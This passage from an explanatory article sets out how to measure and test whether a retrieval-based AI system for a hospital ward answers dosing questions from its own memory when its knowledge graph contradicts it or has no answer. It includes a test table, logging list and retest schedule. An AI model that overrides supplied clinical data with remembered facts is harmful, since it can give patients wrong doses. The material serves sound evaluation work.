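Here *c* is the share of questions on which the graph contradicts memory, and *s* is the share on which the graph has no answer but memory does. *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the leakage rates in those two cases. If the ward had *c* = 10 per cent, *s* = 15 per cent, *L*₁ = 20 per cent and *L*₂ = 40 per cent, the result would be 2 + 6 = 8 per cent. Most of the leaks would come from questions the graph can't answer, and a test that used only altered graphs would miss them.

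No benchmark can supply *c* and *s*, because they depend on what the nurses ask and what the graph contains. The two leakage rates don't transfer well between setups either. In Dell'Oro's thesis, the same small model leaked about twice as often with one search method as with another. Prompt wording, graph size and how well known the facts are can also affect the rates.

Many benchmarks are also deliberately hard. Magesh and colleagues state that their questions don't represent everything lawyers ask and that their rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. The misconception test by Chen and colleagues used the most misleading text available. Such studies are useful for finding out what can go wrong and choosing which models to try first.

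### A test plan for a new system

The following plan is for a system like the ward's. The team should run it on a copy of the graph so that no altered dose can reach a patient. The questions should come from staff or from the logs of an existing service. The team asks each question three times without the graph and keeps 300 that the model answers consistently, so it may need to start with 500 or more.

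| Graph | Prompt | Questions | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | As deployed | 300 | Wrong answers and needless abstentions |
| Altered | As deployed | 300 | Memory answers |
| Silent | As deployed | 300 | Memory answers and wrong guesses |
| Altered, with codes for names | As deployed | 100 | Reading errors |
| Intact, altered and silent | Without the ban | 100 on each | Change in leaks and abstentions |
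| Intact, altered and silent | Memory explicitly allowed | 100 on each | Whether wording affects the model at all |

This takes 1,600 replies, plus at least 900 for the closed-book test. About a third of the altered graphs should change a relation rather than a name, and every graph should be as large as those in real use. If the system flags disagreements, the team should also plant some gross errors, such as 30 g instead of 3 g, and count how many the system flags.

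A small graph may not contain 300 separate facts. With 80, a test with no failures shows only that the failure rate is likely below 3.7 per cent. Asking about each fact in four different ways doesn't fix this, because the rewordings aren't independent.

If the system writes paragraphs, a person should also check 300 complete answers to ordinary questions, claim by claim. This takes 100 hours if each answer has 20 claims and each claim takes a minute to check. Limiting answers to five claims cuts the time to 25 hours and makes leaks less likely.

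The team should set the pass mark before seeing any results. For doses, a sensible standard is no answers from memory, whether the graph has been altered or lacks the answer, and needless abstentions below perhaps 5 per cent. The published studies suggest that many systems would fail. If a system does fail, the ward could have the software display the limit directly from the database and use the model only to choose the query.

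Once the system is in use, it should log enough for someone to reconstruct any answer:

- the question and the complete reply
- the exact triples in the prompt, in order, and the version of the graph
- the full prompt, the model's version and its settings
- any citations, flags and corrections by staff

The team should repeat the whole test after any change to the model, the prompt or the search method, and after a large change to the graph. A monthly run of 50 questions on altered graphs and 50 on silent ones is also worthwhile, because a hosted model can change without its users doing anything. Chen and colleagues note that a provider can alter the surrounding software without changing the model's version, and that the Gemini version they tested had a shutdown date of June 2026. Fifty questions are too few to detect a small change, but they would probably reveal a jump from 1 to 10 per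 cent.

Some of the questions in each full retest should be new. Magesh and colleagues point out that testing a commercial tool reveals the questions to the vendor, who may then fix those particular errors without fixing the underlying problem.
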